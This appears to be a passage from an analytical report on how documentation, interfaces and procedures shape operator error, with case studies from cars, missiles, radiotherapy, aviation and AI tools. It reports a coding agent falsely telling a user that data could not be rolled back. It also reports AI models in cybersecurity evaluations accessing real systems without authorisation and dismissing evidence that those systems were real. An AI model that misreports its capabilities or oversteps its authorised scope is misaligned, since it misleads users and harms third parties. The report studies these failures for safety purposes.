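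There is less reason to think a better manual would have helped in the Philadelphia crash. The driver was impaired, going 27 mph over the limit and likely using a phone. Ford's manual already warned several times against using hand-held devices, so at least some correct and relevant text had no effect on her.

Researchers could still find out whether the omission matters to drivers in general. They could ask owners of the same model what the car will do at 75 mph if a stopped vehicle appears ahead. If nearly all answer that it may not brake, the omission has done little harm, since people have learned the limit elsewhere. If most expect it to brake, researchers could give half of them the missing sentence, then test what they remember a month later and record how often they look away from the road. If the sentence changed what drivers believed but not how often they looked away, that would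 mean the manual had misled people but correcting it would not prevent this kind of crash.

The NTSB cites a similar survey, in which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety questioned owners of partially automated cars from three manufacturers. The share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% by manufacturer, and the more comfortable owners reported doing more things other than driving. These results show that beliefs differ between products and correlate with behaviour, but they don't separate the influence of the manual from that of the advertising, the design or the kind of person who buys each car.

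With invented numbers, it is possible to see how much to hope for. If one owner in five reads the new sentence, half of those remember it when it matters, and half of those who remember watch the road because of it, then

0.20 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.05

and the sentence helps one driver in twenty. That would justify printing it, since a sentence costs almost nothing. It would not justify leaving the car as it is.

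### Ford's research and the advertising

Ford measured drivers' beliefs about such systems before it released BlueCruise, according to confidential presentations from 2018 and 2019 that it submitted to NHTSA and that The Wall Street Journal reviewed. In June 2018, Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise, a similar system from General Motors, on a highway in Michigan. One in four participants wrongly believed that Super Cruise would steer the car back if it left its lane, when the driver has to do so. Eighty percent did not notice the first warning to take the wheel, a flashing green light, although they noticed later ones.

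In 2019, Ford tested a system it was developing on Highway 101 in California. 60% of participants believed that the car would steer itself back into the lane, and more than half did not press the correct cruise control button. When Ford simulated an event that required drivers to take over, 10% did not respond to the first warnings. A Ford presentation concluded that it was "still not clear to the driver" who was responsible for getting the car back into its lane.

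Ford told the newspaper that it had improved the dashboard graphics and messages before the 2021 launch. It also said that nearly 100% of participants in pre-launch tests understood the "critical components" of the driver-assistance features after a single drive, and that it had since found no signs of confusion in customer feedback or its own research. General Motors objected that the 2018 results do not reflect its current system or how familiar customers now are with hands-free driving.

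The results in the newspaper show that Ford knew how to find a false belief and how common one could be, but they concern lanes, buttons and warnings, so they don't show what drivers believed about stationary vehicles. Ford's point about learning is plausible for lane keeping, which drivers experience constantly. A single drive is much less likely to teach them about an exception that arises only when the car approaches a stationary vehicle at high speed, unless the instructor mentions it.

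Ford has also denied that the design of its cruise control caused or contributed to either crash. In *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, Skores quotes a company spokesperson who noted that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That finding doesn't settle whether the documentation was adequate. The cruise control was working as Ford designed it when it didn't slow down, but owners could not have learned this from the manual.

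Advertising can create the opposite expectation. *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer* (Funk, 2026) reports that at the NTSB's hearing on the crashes, vice chair Michael Graham complained that automakers tell drivers about the trouble with stationary objects only in the owner's manual, which many people don't read cover to cover. He added that the manual's caveats don't match how companies advertise these systems. Ford's manual didn't even include the caveat about the cruise control's exception.

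Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the board, showed a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct an orchestra with her eyes closed. The scene conflicts with the manual's instruction to watch the road at all times, but few buyers are likely to compare the two, and they may see the commercial years before they open the manual. However, the board says only that marketing may contribute to drivers' misperceptions. To connect the commercial to a crash, investigators would need to know that the driver had seen it and had taken it as a description of the car.

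### The Patriot's "very long" run times

Operators can receive a warning and still lack the one number they need. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US General Accounting Office, describes a case from the Gulf War. The Patriot was an air defence system with conventional software and no AI. Once its radar had detected an incoming missile, its computer calculated where in the sky to look for it next, a region called the range gate. The calculation used the time on the system's internal clock, which counted tenths of a second from when the crew switched the system on. Converting this count into a form the computer could use lost a little precision, and the error grew in proportion to the running time.

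| Hours of continuous operation | Clock error in seconds | Shift of the range gate in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

On 11 February 1991, the Army's Patriot Project Office received Israeli data that showed a shift of 20% after eight hours. According to officials at the office, the system would lose an Iraqi Scud missile once the shift reached 50%. Because the shift was proportional to time, they could have calculated the limit in one line:

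8 hours × 50 / 20 = 20 hours

On 21 February 1991, the Patriot Project Office warned users of the missile system that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, the area where the radar looks for its target. The message said that improved software was on its way but did not define "very long". Army officials told the US General Accounting Office that they had presumed nobody would run a Patriot battery long enough for it to fail, so they saw no need for more detail.

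On February 21, 1991, the Army warned users of the Patriot missile system that "very long run times" could cause targeting errors, but it didn't say how long was too long. After about 20 hours, the error was large enough for the system to lose a target. Four days after the warning, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for over 100 hours when it failed to track a Scud, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. The corrected software arrived the next day.

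The officials' presumption fitted the Patriot's original purpose, which was to move around Europe and operate for only a few hours in each place. In Saudi Arabia and Israel, however, the Army generally placed batteries in permanent positions, so the message was based on an outdated idea of how crews used the system.

Better text would probably have made more difference here than in the BlueCruise crashes. The office knew about the fault and had the data to calculate the limit, and crews could reset the clock to zero by switching the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds. Restarting every eight hours would have kept a battery out of action for about 0.3% of the time, and a crew can follow the instruction "restart at least every eight hours" without knowing about the clock. It is still an inference that the message's wording affected the crew at Dhahran, because GAO does not record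 whether they saw the message or what they took "very long" to mean.

### The Therac-25's unexplained codes and false assurances

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by the Canadian company AECL, gave several patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstruct what the operators saw and what AECL told them.

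On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed in a treatment, corrected a mistake and switched on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause", which indicated a low-priority problem. A sheet on the side of the machine listed the code as a "dose input 2" error, and the centre had no manual or other document explaining it further. A company technician later testified that it meant a dose either too high or too low. The display showed 6 units delivered out of 202, which suggested an underdose. The machine often paused for harmless reasons, so the operator pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did.

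The first beam had already given the patient an overdose, and the second struck him as he was getting up to find help. He had been prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months after the overdose.

*Malfunction 54* was one of many unexplained codes. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, describes messages that consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. It quotes an FDA memorandum stating that the operator's manual did not address these codes. The maintenance manual listed the numbers without explaining them.

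A sheet that read "The dose may be far too high. Do not proceed. Check the patient" might have stopped the operator from pressing "P". It could not have prevented the first overdose, which came from a software fault triggered when an operator edited the treatment quickly. Even with the warning, the operator might still have proceeded, because the display showed an underdose and she had long experience of harmless pauses. She could not check on the patient from her desk, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

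AECL also gave hospitals false information about safety. After a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed strange parallel burns, the hospital asked the company for an explanation. AECL replied in February 1986 that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused them, and added two pages of technical reasons. An earlier letter had claimed that recent modifications improved safety by a factor of at least 100,000. Quoting the earlier letter, the hospital's physicist later wrote that, because of the new safety devices, the staff had not believed there was an overdose.

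The physicist's account is unusually direct evidence of how a document shapes a reader's mental model, because he recorded both his belief and its source. He wrote it about a year later, after a second overdose at the same hospital, when the staff had reason to stress how the company had misled them. But his account fits what they did at the time. They x-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the burns, and finally recorded the cause as unknown.

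In Tyler, an AECL engineer reportedly told the centre after the first accident that the machine could not overdose a patient. An outside firm found no electrical fault, the centre's physicist checked the calibration, and the machine went back into use on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator saw "Malfunction 54" again while treating a patient who died on 1 May. The centre had other reasons for resuming treatment besides the company's assurance, but Leveson and Turner point out that AECL must at least have known of two earlier incidents when its staff denied knowing of any.

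### What an AI assistant tells users about itself

Users of a general-purpose assistant can ask it what it does, for example whether it can read a scanned contract, whether it will remember a conversation tomorrow or whether they can undo a change. Its answers are part of the instructions for use, even though nobody at the developer wrote or checked them.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit reportedly told its user that the data could not be rolled back to an earlier version, when in fact it could. A user who believes such an answer has no reason to try a rollback, and may spend days rebuilding the data by hand or damage the copy they could have restored. One reported incident can't show how common such answers are, but it does show that a false statement about a system can understate its abilities, in this case by hiding a safety feature that the developer had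 built.

These answers can have most of the faults in the table above. If the developer adds a feature after training the model and doesn't give the model a description of it, the answer may describe an older version of the product. An assistant may also promise something that the official help page rules out. Unlike a printed manual, the answer can change with the wording of the question, so evaluators have to ask each question in many ways and compare the answers with what the product does.

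People are also more likely to read a model's answer than a manual, because they have just asked the question and the answer appears when they need it. A correct answer is therefore more useful than the same information in a manual, but a false one is more dangerous. For functions such as undo and recovery, developers can reduce this danger by showing the available options in a fixed part of the screen that the model does not write.

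### If operators do not read manuals

People who don't read a manual cover to cover may still look up the page they need, so faults in it may still cause errors. Those faults could hardly cause errors if nobody read the manual at all. Graham's remark about owner's manuals suggests that people don't read them, but this is an impression, and he gives no figure for it.

Research on driving offers firmer evidence for a related worry, that people who know an instruction don't follow it. In a 2025 study of everyday driving by Mueller and others, cited by the NTSB, drivers using systems that require hands on the wheel received a first warning for taking their hands off every 3.2 miles on average. Drivers warned that often know the rule. In a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, the system steered for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.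 These figures suggest that some instructions fail even after they reach the operator, a problem that better manuals are less likely to fix than a low reading rate.

Instructions to stay attentive may be a special case, however, because people have to keep up an effort for hours while nothing happens. Operators may far more reliably follow instructions about one definite action, such as "restart every eight hours" or "do not press P after this code", but we can't tell from the driving figures whether they do.

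Professional operators may also be more likely than car owners to read documentation. The staff at Yakima read AECL's letters closely enough to quote them, and the Patriot office sent its warning to military users in a message rather than in a book. Where few operators read the manual, trainers, dealers and journalists may still read it and pass on what they learn. If Ford's manual had mentioned the 65 mph exception, a salesperson could have explained it during a test drive.

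The objection that nobody reads the manual doesn't excuse leaving information out of it. An owner who had read every page of Ford's manual would still not have learned about the exception. A developer who makes this objection can't then count the manual's warnings as a safeguard.

To find out how much a manual matters for a particular product, evaluators need to know how many operators have seen the passage about a critical task and can still act on it. This is more useful than knowing how much of the manual they have read overall. For example, if a forty-page manual explains the "Acknowledge" button only on page 22, a nurse who has read only that page is better prepared to use the button than one who has read all the others.

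## How interfaces and operating procedures shape what operators do

A nurse who has read page 22 of the manual knows that "Acknowledge" stops further alerts for eight hours. The manual can't show her whether a colleague pressed it earlier in the evening. She has to find that out from the screen, and she needs time to look. Four kinds of interface problem are well documented:

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | With the hospital tool |
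|---|---|---|
| Mode confusion | The operator believes the system is in a different mode from its actual one | A nurse waits for an alert that a colleague has switched off |
| Alert fatigue | After many alerts that needed no action, the operator stops examining new ones | She dismisses the fifteenth alert of the night without reading it |
| Automation bias | The operator follows wrong advice, or misses a problem that the system did not flag | She passes a pale patient because his score is 22 |
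| False precision | A displayed number looks more exact than the evidence behind it | She visits a patient at 72.4 before one at 71.1, although the difference means nothing |

Any of the four could lead to the same missed patient, but they need different fixes. A clearer status display helps with the first but does little for the second.

### Mode confusion on Asiana flight 214

A *mode* is a state that determines how a system responds to its inputs. On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The aircraft had an autothrottle, conventional software that can hold a set speed by adjusting engine thrust, though not in every mode. NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) reconstructs how the crew lost this protection:

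1. The aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change speed" to descend faster.
2. The aircraft was below the altitude set in the autopilot, so the autopilot began a climb.
3. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
4. This switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed.
5. The pilot lowered the nose. Neither he, nor the instructor beside him, nor the observer noticed the change to HOLD.

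At about 200 feet, the crew realised that the aircraft was too low and too slow. They began to abort the landing below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away.

The pilot missed the change of mode and also misunderstood what the autothrottle would do. A bigger HOLD label might have solved only the first problem. An Informa Markets article by someone who took part in closing the investigation shows how easy this misunderstanding was to make. A fully disconnected autothrottle comes back on when the aircraft gets too slow, but one that is still connected and in HOLD does not. Even the ground instructor who had taught the captain's class did not know this.

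In the Asiana crash, unlike the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB named documentation as a contributing factor. It found that Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described the automation inadequately, which "increased the likelihood of mode error". The probable cause was still the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach. Fatigue also contributed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilot felt stressed because, outside the simulator, he had never flown a visual approach in a 777 without a glideslope.

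In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the US aviation regulator not only to require better documentation and training from Boeing but also to develop guidance for making such interfaces more intuitive. It asked for new low-speed alerts too, because manufacturers had designed the existing type for cruising, not landing.

AI products have modes too. Some coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer, can be set either to ask for approval before each command or to run every command without asking. A user who has forgotten which setting is on may wait for an approval request while the agent is already running commands.

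### Alert fatigue and approval prompts

In alert fatigue, the operator knows what state the system is in and sees the alert, but no longer examines it. Coding agents can produce many alerts. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* appeared, Claude Code asked by default for approval of every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

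Users approved 93% of these prompts at the time of that launch, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented, compared with 3% of individual requests.

However, an approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands and a reviewer who never looks approves 100%. Users may also reject a plan only because they want a different feature. To find out whether people read the prompts, an evaluator has to insert a dangerous command and see whether they approve it.

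Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

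Fatigue would produce a fall of that kind, but about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on, so fatigue built up during the session explains only part of the failure. Some testers may have brought the habit of clicking approve from their own work, and others may not have cared about a project that wasn't theirs. Anthropic also had a stake in the result, since it published the study to support making an automatic check the default. That check blocked 89% of the same commands.

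Tired operators also change the system by removing permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. An evaluation of the agent with its prompts on would not describe those sessions.

The usual remedy is to interrupt people less often, so that they pay attention when it happens. Anthropic's check blocks risky actions without asking the user, and manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Users click less, but those who rarely see a prompt may conclude that anything the agent does without asking is safe, even though the check missed 11% of the planted commands.

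### Automation bias

That conclusion would be a form of *automation bias*. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that people make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice from an automated aid and errors of omission when they miss problems it did not flag. Alert fatigue makes operators respond too little to a system, whereas automation bias makes them rely on it too much. Both can contribute to a single click on "approve" if the user is tired of prompts and trusts the agent.

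The layout of advice can strengthen the bias even when the advice is useful on the whole. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model's help. The researchers also looked at answers that came with a citation supporting them:

| Physician's response | Without a supporting citation | With one |
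|---|---|---|
| Adopts a correct recommendation | 34% | 77% |
| Resists an incorrect recommendation | 92% | 35% |

A supporting citation therefore went with more trust in good and bad advice alike. Whether that is worth having depends on how often the model is right when it and the physician disagree. Let *p* be that share, counting only disagreements in which one of them is right. The citation improves the final answers if

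0.43p > 0.57(1 − p)

which means that the model has to be right in more than 57% of these disagreements. The calculation assumes that the citations caused the difference. They may not have, because physicians judged for themselves which sources supported an answer, and those answers may have looked more convincing anyway.

Estimates of the damage vary widely, partly because researchers divide by different totals. In a trial of an AI tool for lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that accuracy fell after AI advice in only 0.6% of observations. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, looked separately at the cases where the AI was wrong. There, accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and by 9.6 among students. Both kinds of figure could be true of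 one tool. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and its errors cost ten points of accuracy in those, then the loss over all cases is

0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points

A hospital may find that acceptable on average, particularly if correct advice brings a larger gain, but it still needs the second figure to know how well its staff can catch the tool's mistakes. Experience only partly protects against these mistakes, as *Augmentation or erosion?* illustrates with a mammography trial involving radiologists.

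Errors of omission are harder to study this way because participants usually receive an answer for every case, whereas a nurse on a ward gets no message about most patients.

### False precision in displayed confidence

Many systems show a number with their advice, such as "confidence 94%". That number is *calibrated* if the system is right in about 94% of the cases where it shows it. AI systems are often systematically overconfident or underconfident, as *Learning to Trust* (2026) points out.

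Even a calibrated number can look too exact. Suppose the hospital tool shows a risk of 72.4% for a patient, and the developer has records of only 50 similar patients, of whom 36 needed intensive care. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28 / 50) ≈ 0.12

so the records are compatible with a risk anywhere from about 60% to 84%. To narrow the margin to half a percentage point, the developer would need roughly 31,000 similar patients. The decimal place misleads a nurse who has to choose whom to visit first, even though the tool's advice, "this patient is at high risk", may be correct. That separates false precision from automation bias, which concerns wrong advice or a missing warning.

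Operators respond to displayed confidence scores. In an experiment on breast-cancer diagnosis, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that low displayed confidence reduced participants' trust in the AI and their agreement with it, and made them take longer to reach a diagnosis. High confidence raised trust slightly. The response to low scores is useful if those scores mark the doubtful cases, but otherwise clinicians spend the extra time on the wrong patients.

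There is a case for exaggerating a model's confidence. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites earlier work in which people made more accurate decisions when a model appeared more confident than it was. This could happen when people discount advice that is better than their own judgement. But the exaggeration would also make them more likely to follow the model when it is wrong, and a hospital that discovered the exaggeration would have reason to distrust every other number on the screen.

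*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends translating confidence into terms people already understand and, where possible, into suggested actions. The hospital tool could show "examine within 15 minutes" instead of 72.4. Categories also have a drawback, because patients who score 59 and 61 would get different instructions even though the difference is probably noise.

### Work as written and work as done

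What staff do (*work as done*) can differ from what a procedure describes (*work as written*), as it did several times on Asiana flight 214. The airline's procedures required pilots to call out certain changes to the autopilot settings, but the crew did so inconsistently. The pilot flying didn't call out "flight level change" when he selected it, and the instructor, who was probably busy with the flaps, didn't notice.

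Another difference involved an informal habit among Asiana pilots. On visual approaches, they switched off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, and then switched the monitoring pilot's back on. The instructor followed this habit loosely, so the two were never off at the same time. The NTSB found that if they had been, the autothrottle would have changed mode and held the correct approach speed of 137 knots. An evaluator working only from the written procedures could not have known that the order in which pilots used the two switches could determine whether the autothrottle held that speed.

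Operators sometimes depart from a procedure because they don't have time to follow it. With the hospital's alert threshold lowered to 40, the prescribed examinations take three and three-quarter hours a night. If staffing leaves only two hours for them, the nurses can examine at most eight of the fifteen patients. They have to decide which seven to skip, although the procedure requires them to examine all fifteen. If they choose at random, they leave on average 47% of the correct alerts without an examination, however good the model is.

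Differences like this help explain why a product can succeed in one hospital and disappoint in another. In *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*, Biro, Pines and colleagues (2026) discuss tools that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. They separate the technology, the interface and the organisation around them, and attribute much of the variation between sites to factors such as workflow and staffing. A wrong note might come from the model, from a screen that makes errors hard to spot or from a noisy room. The framework is based on its authors' experience and earlier literature, so it does not estimate how much each of the three contributes.

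An operator can run out of time to correct the system. Asiana required crews to abort the landing, or go around, if the approach was not stable by 500 feet. At that height the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute, when it should have been descending at about 700. At that rate, it would have taken 15 seconds to reach 200 feet, where the crew noticed the danger, and another five to reach 100 feet. The rule required the decision at a height where the crew could still act on it. Below 100 feet the aircraft was no longer capable of going around, although the crew still had the authority to attempt it.

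Time pressure may also make errors worse without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other medical experts received AI advice while estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct first judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. The rate was similar with and without time pressure, but under pressure the estimates in these cases were further from the truth. The researchers had too few cases to test this difference statistically.

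An escalation rule determines who may act when the first person can't. If the hospital's nurse has to wait for one doctor who covers three wards, an early alert may not help the patient. A rule that lets her call the intensive-care team after ten minutes without an answer could help more than a better model, provided the team has someone to send.

### Anthropic's evaluations and the open internet connection

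Written instructions can also fail to match the actual set-up when two organisations share the work. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case from tests that asked AI models to find hidden information in simulated computer networks. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. Its testing partner, Irregular, ran the environment, which did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew this at the time. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

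In these tests, a model read the instructions instead of a human operator, but its position was similar to that of a nurse whose manual describes last year's settings.

Each company could have believed its own part was set up correctly. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, so an open connection can be correct in one exercise and a fault in another. Irregular plans a clearer process for documenting each set-up and agreeing on it with customers. It had also chosen a fictional company name that turned out to match a real web domain. People register new domains all the time, so a scenario can become unsafe without anyone editing it. Irregular therefore wants to recheck the names before each run.

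Human monitoring was a weak safeguard. Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation with thousands of simulations. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs were full of behaviour that looked like an attack because the exercise required it. Irregular considers manual review necessary but insufficient. Checking the connection before the first run would have been far easier than finding its effects afterwards.

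The false sentence in the prompt doesn't fully explain what the models did. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to behave as intended. It withdrew that assessment in September after finding a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic now believes that the models acted recklessly and explained away considerable evidence that the systems were real.

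Anthropic also reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence, which no investigator can do with a pilot or a driver. Stronger hints that the environment was real made little difference to Mythos 5 until the evidence was unambiguous. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus 4.7 significantly less likely to continue. Accurate information would therefore probably have helped, but not equally for every model. None of the original prompts specified which systems were in scope.

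The fourth incident also involved a broken exit. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* reports that the model tried eight times to quit a task it could no longer complete, but a misconfiguration prevented it. Testers could have found that fault by trying the exit before the exercise began.

### When the system itself is unpredictable

A sceptic could reply that attention to screens and procedures is misplaced if the model fails without warning. A display can mark doubtful cases only if something distinguishes them from the others. Otherwise, extra information may only make people more confident. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations raised participants' average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81, but their answers were no more accurate than with the AI's prediction alone. *Beyond the Steeper Curve*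 (2026) describes a similar result, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers without helping them tell which ones were correct.

This is a good argument against expecting an interface to reveal errors that the developer can't detect either, but it doesn't cover systems that behave predictably and still confuse people. The 777's autothrottle followed fixed rules, and the crew lost control of their speed because they didn't know which rule applied.

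Operators can also catch an error they couldn't have predicted, if checking is easy. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced overreliance when verifying an answer took much less effort than solving the problem. It also cites research in which people relied less on the AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. A pharmacist can check a warning against a reference book if it names both drugs, but not if it reads only "high risk, 94%." When operators can't catch an error in time, an undo function or a working stop button can still limit the harm.

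The objection is strongest when it comes to time. Suppose a pharmacy handles 200 prescriptions a day, 20 of them for children, and a full check takes one minute. If the tool's misses all involve children's doses, the manual can direct pharmacists to check those 20 prescriptions, which takes 20 minutes. If the misses could be anywhere, pharmacists have to check all 200, which takes three hours and 20 minutes and removes most of the reason for buying the tool. If the pharmacy doesn't have that time, a better warning screen can't make up for it.

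## Checking the interface and documentation by inspection

A reviewer with the hospital tool, its manual and a few made-up patients can find many faults in a day, before any nurse takes part. Inspection is inexpensive and easy to repeat. It works best on questions that don't depend on how people behave, such as whether the manual is accurate. A reviewer's claims about what nurses will do with a button or a warning are predictions that still need to be tested.

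### Two-way tracing

Two-way tracing compares the manual with the system in both directions. Going from the manual to the system, reviewers turn each claim into a test:

1. They list every claim in the manual, the on-screen text and the training slides, and split sentences that make two claims.
2. For each claim, they write down a starting state, an action and the result that would make the claim true.
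3. They run the test on a stated version with stated settings.
4. If the result differs, the developer corrects the software or the sentence.

Going from the system to the manual, reviewers list every behaviour and limit that could affect a patient's safety, such as thresholds, delays, lost connections and groups of patients for whom the model does badly. They compile the list from design records, model tests and complaints. Next to each item, they note which statement covers it and where the operator will see it.

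| Sentence in the manual | Check | Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An alert appears when a patient's score reaches 60." | Load test patients with scores of 59, 60 and 61 | True: alerts appear for 60 and 61 only | Keep the sentence |
| "Scores based on readings more than two hours old appear in grey." | Enter no new blood pressure for four hours | False: the score stays white | Make the score turn grey |
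| "The tool gives staff early warning of deterioration." | None possible, because the sentence gives no time, rate or group of patients | Untestably vague | State all three |
| No sentence | Cut the connection to the patient records | Missing: the screen goes on showing the last scores as if they were current | Show a warning on the screen and explain it in the manual |

The reviewers found the frozen-score problem in the design records, where an engineer had noted that the software keeps the last values when it gets no answer. They could not have found it by checking the manual's sentences, because none of them mentions a lost connection. Similarly, a list of the limits of Ford's cruise control would have exposed the BlueCruise omission, which a check of the manual's sentences could easily have missed.

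Tracing misses two kinds of problem. The first is a limit that nobody knows about, which can't be on the list. The beta-blocker problem, for example, stays hidden until someone tests the model separately on patients who take beta-blockers. The second is a statement that matches the system but appears where nobody looks. The "Acknowledge" button passes in both directions because page 22 describes it correctly. Reviewers should therefore record where each statement appears, since operators are much less likely to see an explanation on page 22 than one on the button.

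### Task analysis and use-related risk analysis

A forty-page manual may contain hundreds of claims, and tracing doesn't show which of them matter most. For that, reviewers begin with the work. In a *task analysis*, they divide a job into steps and write down what the operator has to see, know and do at each one. In a *use-related risk analysis*, they ask how each step could go wrong, what harm could follow and what would prevent it. Part of the analysis for answering an alert might look like this:

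| Task | Possible use error | Harm | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | The nurse is at a bedside and can't see the screen | Nobody examines the patient | Send the alert to a handset as well |
| Find the right patient | She opens the record of someone with the same surname | The wrong patient gets the examination | Show the bed number and age beside the name |
| Record that she has seen the alert | She presses "Acknowledge" and silences the next eight hours | A later decline goes unnoticed | Separate "Seen" from "Silence", and ask how long the silence should last |
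| Judge how current the score is | She takes a four-hour-old score for a new one | Treatment starts late | Show the age of the oldest reading |

The result is a list of critical tasks, which later tests with people have to cover, and a list of safeguards to build. If a safeguard is a sentence in the manual, it also goes on the tracing list. The safeguards are only proposals. For example, sending every alert to a handset may solve the first problem but add to the alarms that nurses already ignore.

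Engineers often rank the entries with a *failure mode and effects analysis*. They rate each possible failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, its frequency and the difficulty of detecting it, then multiply the three ratings. The product can mislead. Suppose that a silenced alert gets 10 for severity, 2 for frequency and 3 for detection, and that opening the wrong tab, which costs the nurse ten seconds, gets 2, 9 and 4. Then

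10 × 2 × 3 = 60 and 2 × 9 × 4 = 72

so the lost ten seconds rank above a possible death. Reviewers can avoid this by selecting critical tasks on severity alone. They rarely have good figures for how often a use error will happen anyway, particularly before release.

Risk assessments can show that operators deserve as much attention as the software. The Radiation Planning Assistant is a web-based tool that outlines organs and tumours on scans and drafts radiotherapy plans, mainly for clinics in low- and middle-income countries. In *Leveraging large language models for heuristic usability assessment of medical software*, Court, Smit and colleagues (2026) report that risk assessments of the tool, including failure mode and effects analysis, often identified users' data-entry errors as the most likely failure.

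The main weakness of inspection is that reviewers list only the errors they can imagine. A designer who knows what the "Acknowledge" button does may never think of a nurse pressing it for another reason. Reading complaints about similar products helps, and so does including a reviewer who has worked on a ward.

### Heuristic evaluation

In a *heuristic evaluation*, experts compare an interface with a list of general design principles. Typically, three or more evaluators go through the screens, write down each violation and rate its severity. Evaluators of medical devices often use the 14 principles that Zhang and colleagues published in 2003. For example, users should be able to see what state the system is in and reverse their actions, the terms should be familiar, and help should be easy to reach. Severity ratings run from 0 (no problem) to 4 (a catastrophe that the developer has to fix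 before release).

The "Acknowledge" button violates one principle because its label doesn't match what it does. It violates two more if the list of patients doesn't show whose alerts are silent and the nurse can't switch them back on. An evaluator could report all this in an hour, without reading page 22.

The principles are general, so experts can agree on them and still disagree about a particular screen. For example, showing the age of every reading makes the state of the system more visible but adds clutter, contrary to another principle on the list. Heuristic evaluation is also a poor way to check whether a manual is accurate. The principle on documentation concerns whether users can find the documentation when they need it, so a false statement can satisfy the principle if it is easy to find.

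### ChatGPT as an evaluator

Court and colleagues tested whether a language model could help with this work. They gave ChatGPT, running GPT-5.0, the Radiation Planning Assistant's user guide, technical guide and training videos, along with Zhang's paper. ChatGPT couldn't use the software, and it saw only ten evenly spaced frames from each video. The researchers asked it to score each of six dashboards or processes from 0 to 4 on all 14 principles. They also asked it to explain the problem and suggest improvements wherever it gave a 3 or 4.

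The developers removed duplicates, which left 26 suggestions, and agreed on a score for each. Then 13 people discussed the suggestions at a meeting in Durban in October 2025 and scored them separately. Eleven were medical physicists, and nine had used the tool.

The developers gave no suggestion more than a 2 and gave 11 of them a 0. They considered nine worth acting on. The people at the meeting also gave low scores on average, but they disagreed widely with one another, and with the developers about what mattered. Only three suggestions got a 3 or 4 from at least three of them, and the developers had scored all three as no problem at all:

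| Suggestion | Developers' score | Users' average | Users who gave 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users view or download upload logs | 0 | 2.1 | 5 of 13 |
| Let users reopen a request | 0 | 1.9 | 4 of 13 |
| Stop users from continuing until checks on their data pass | 0 | 1.5 | 5 of 13 |

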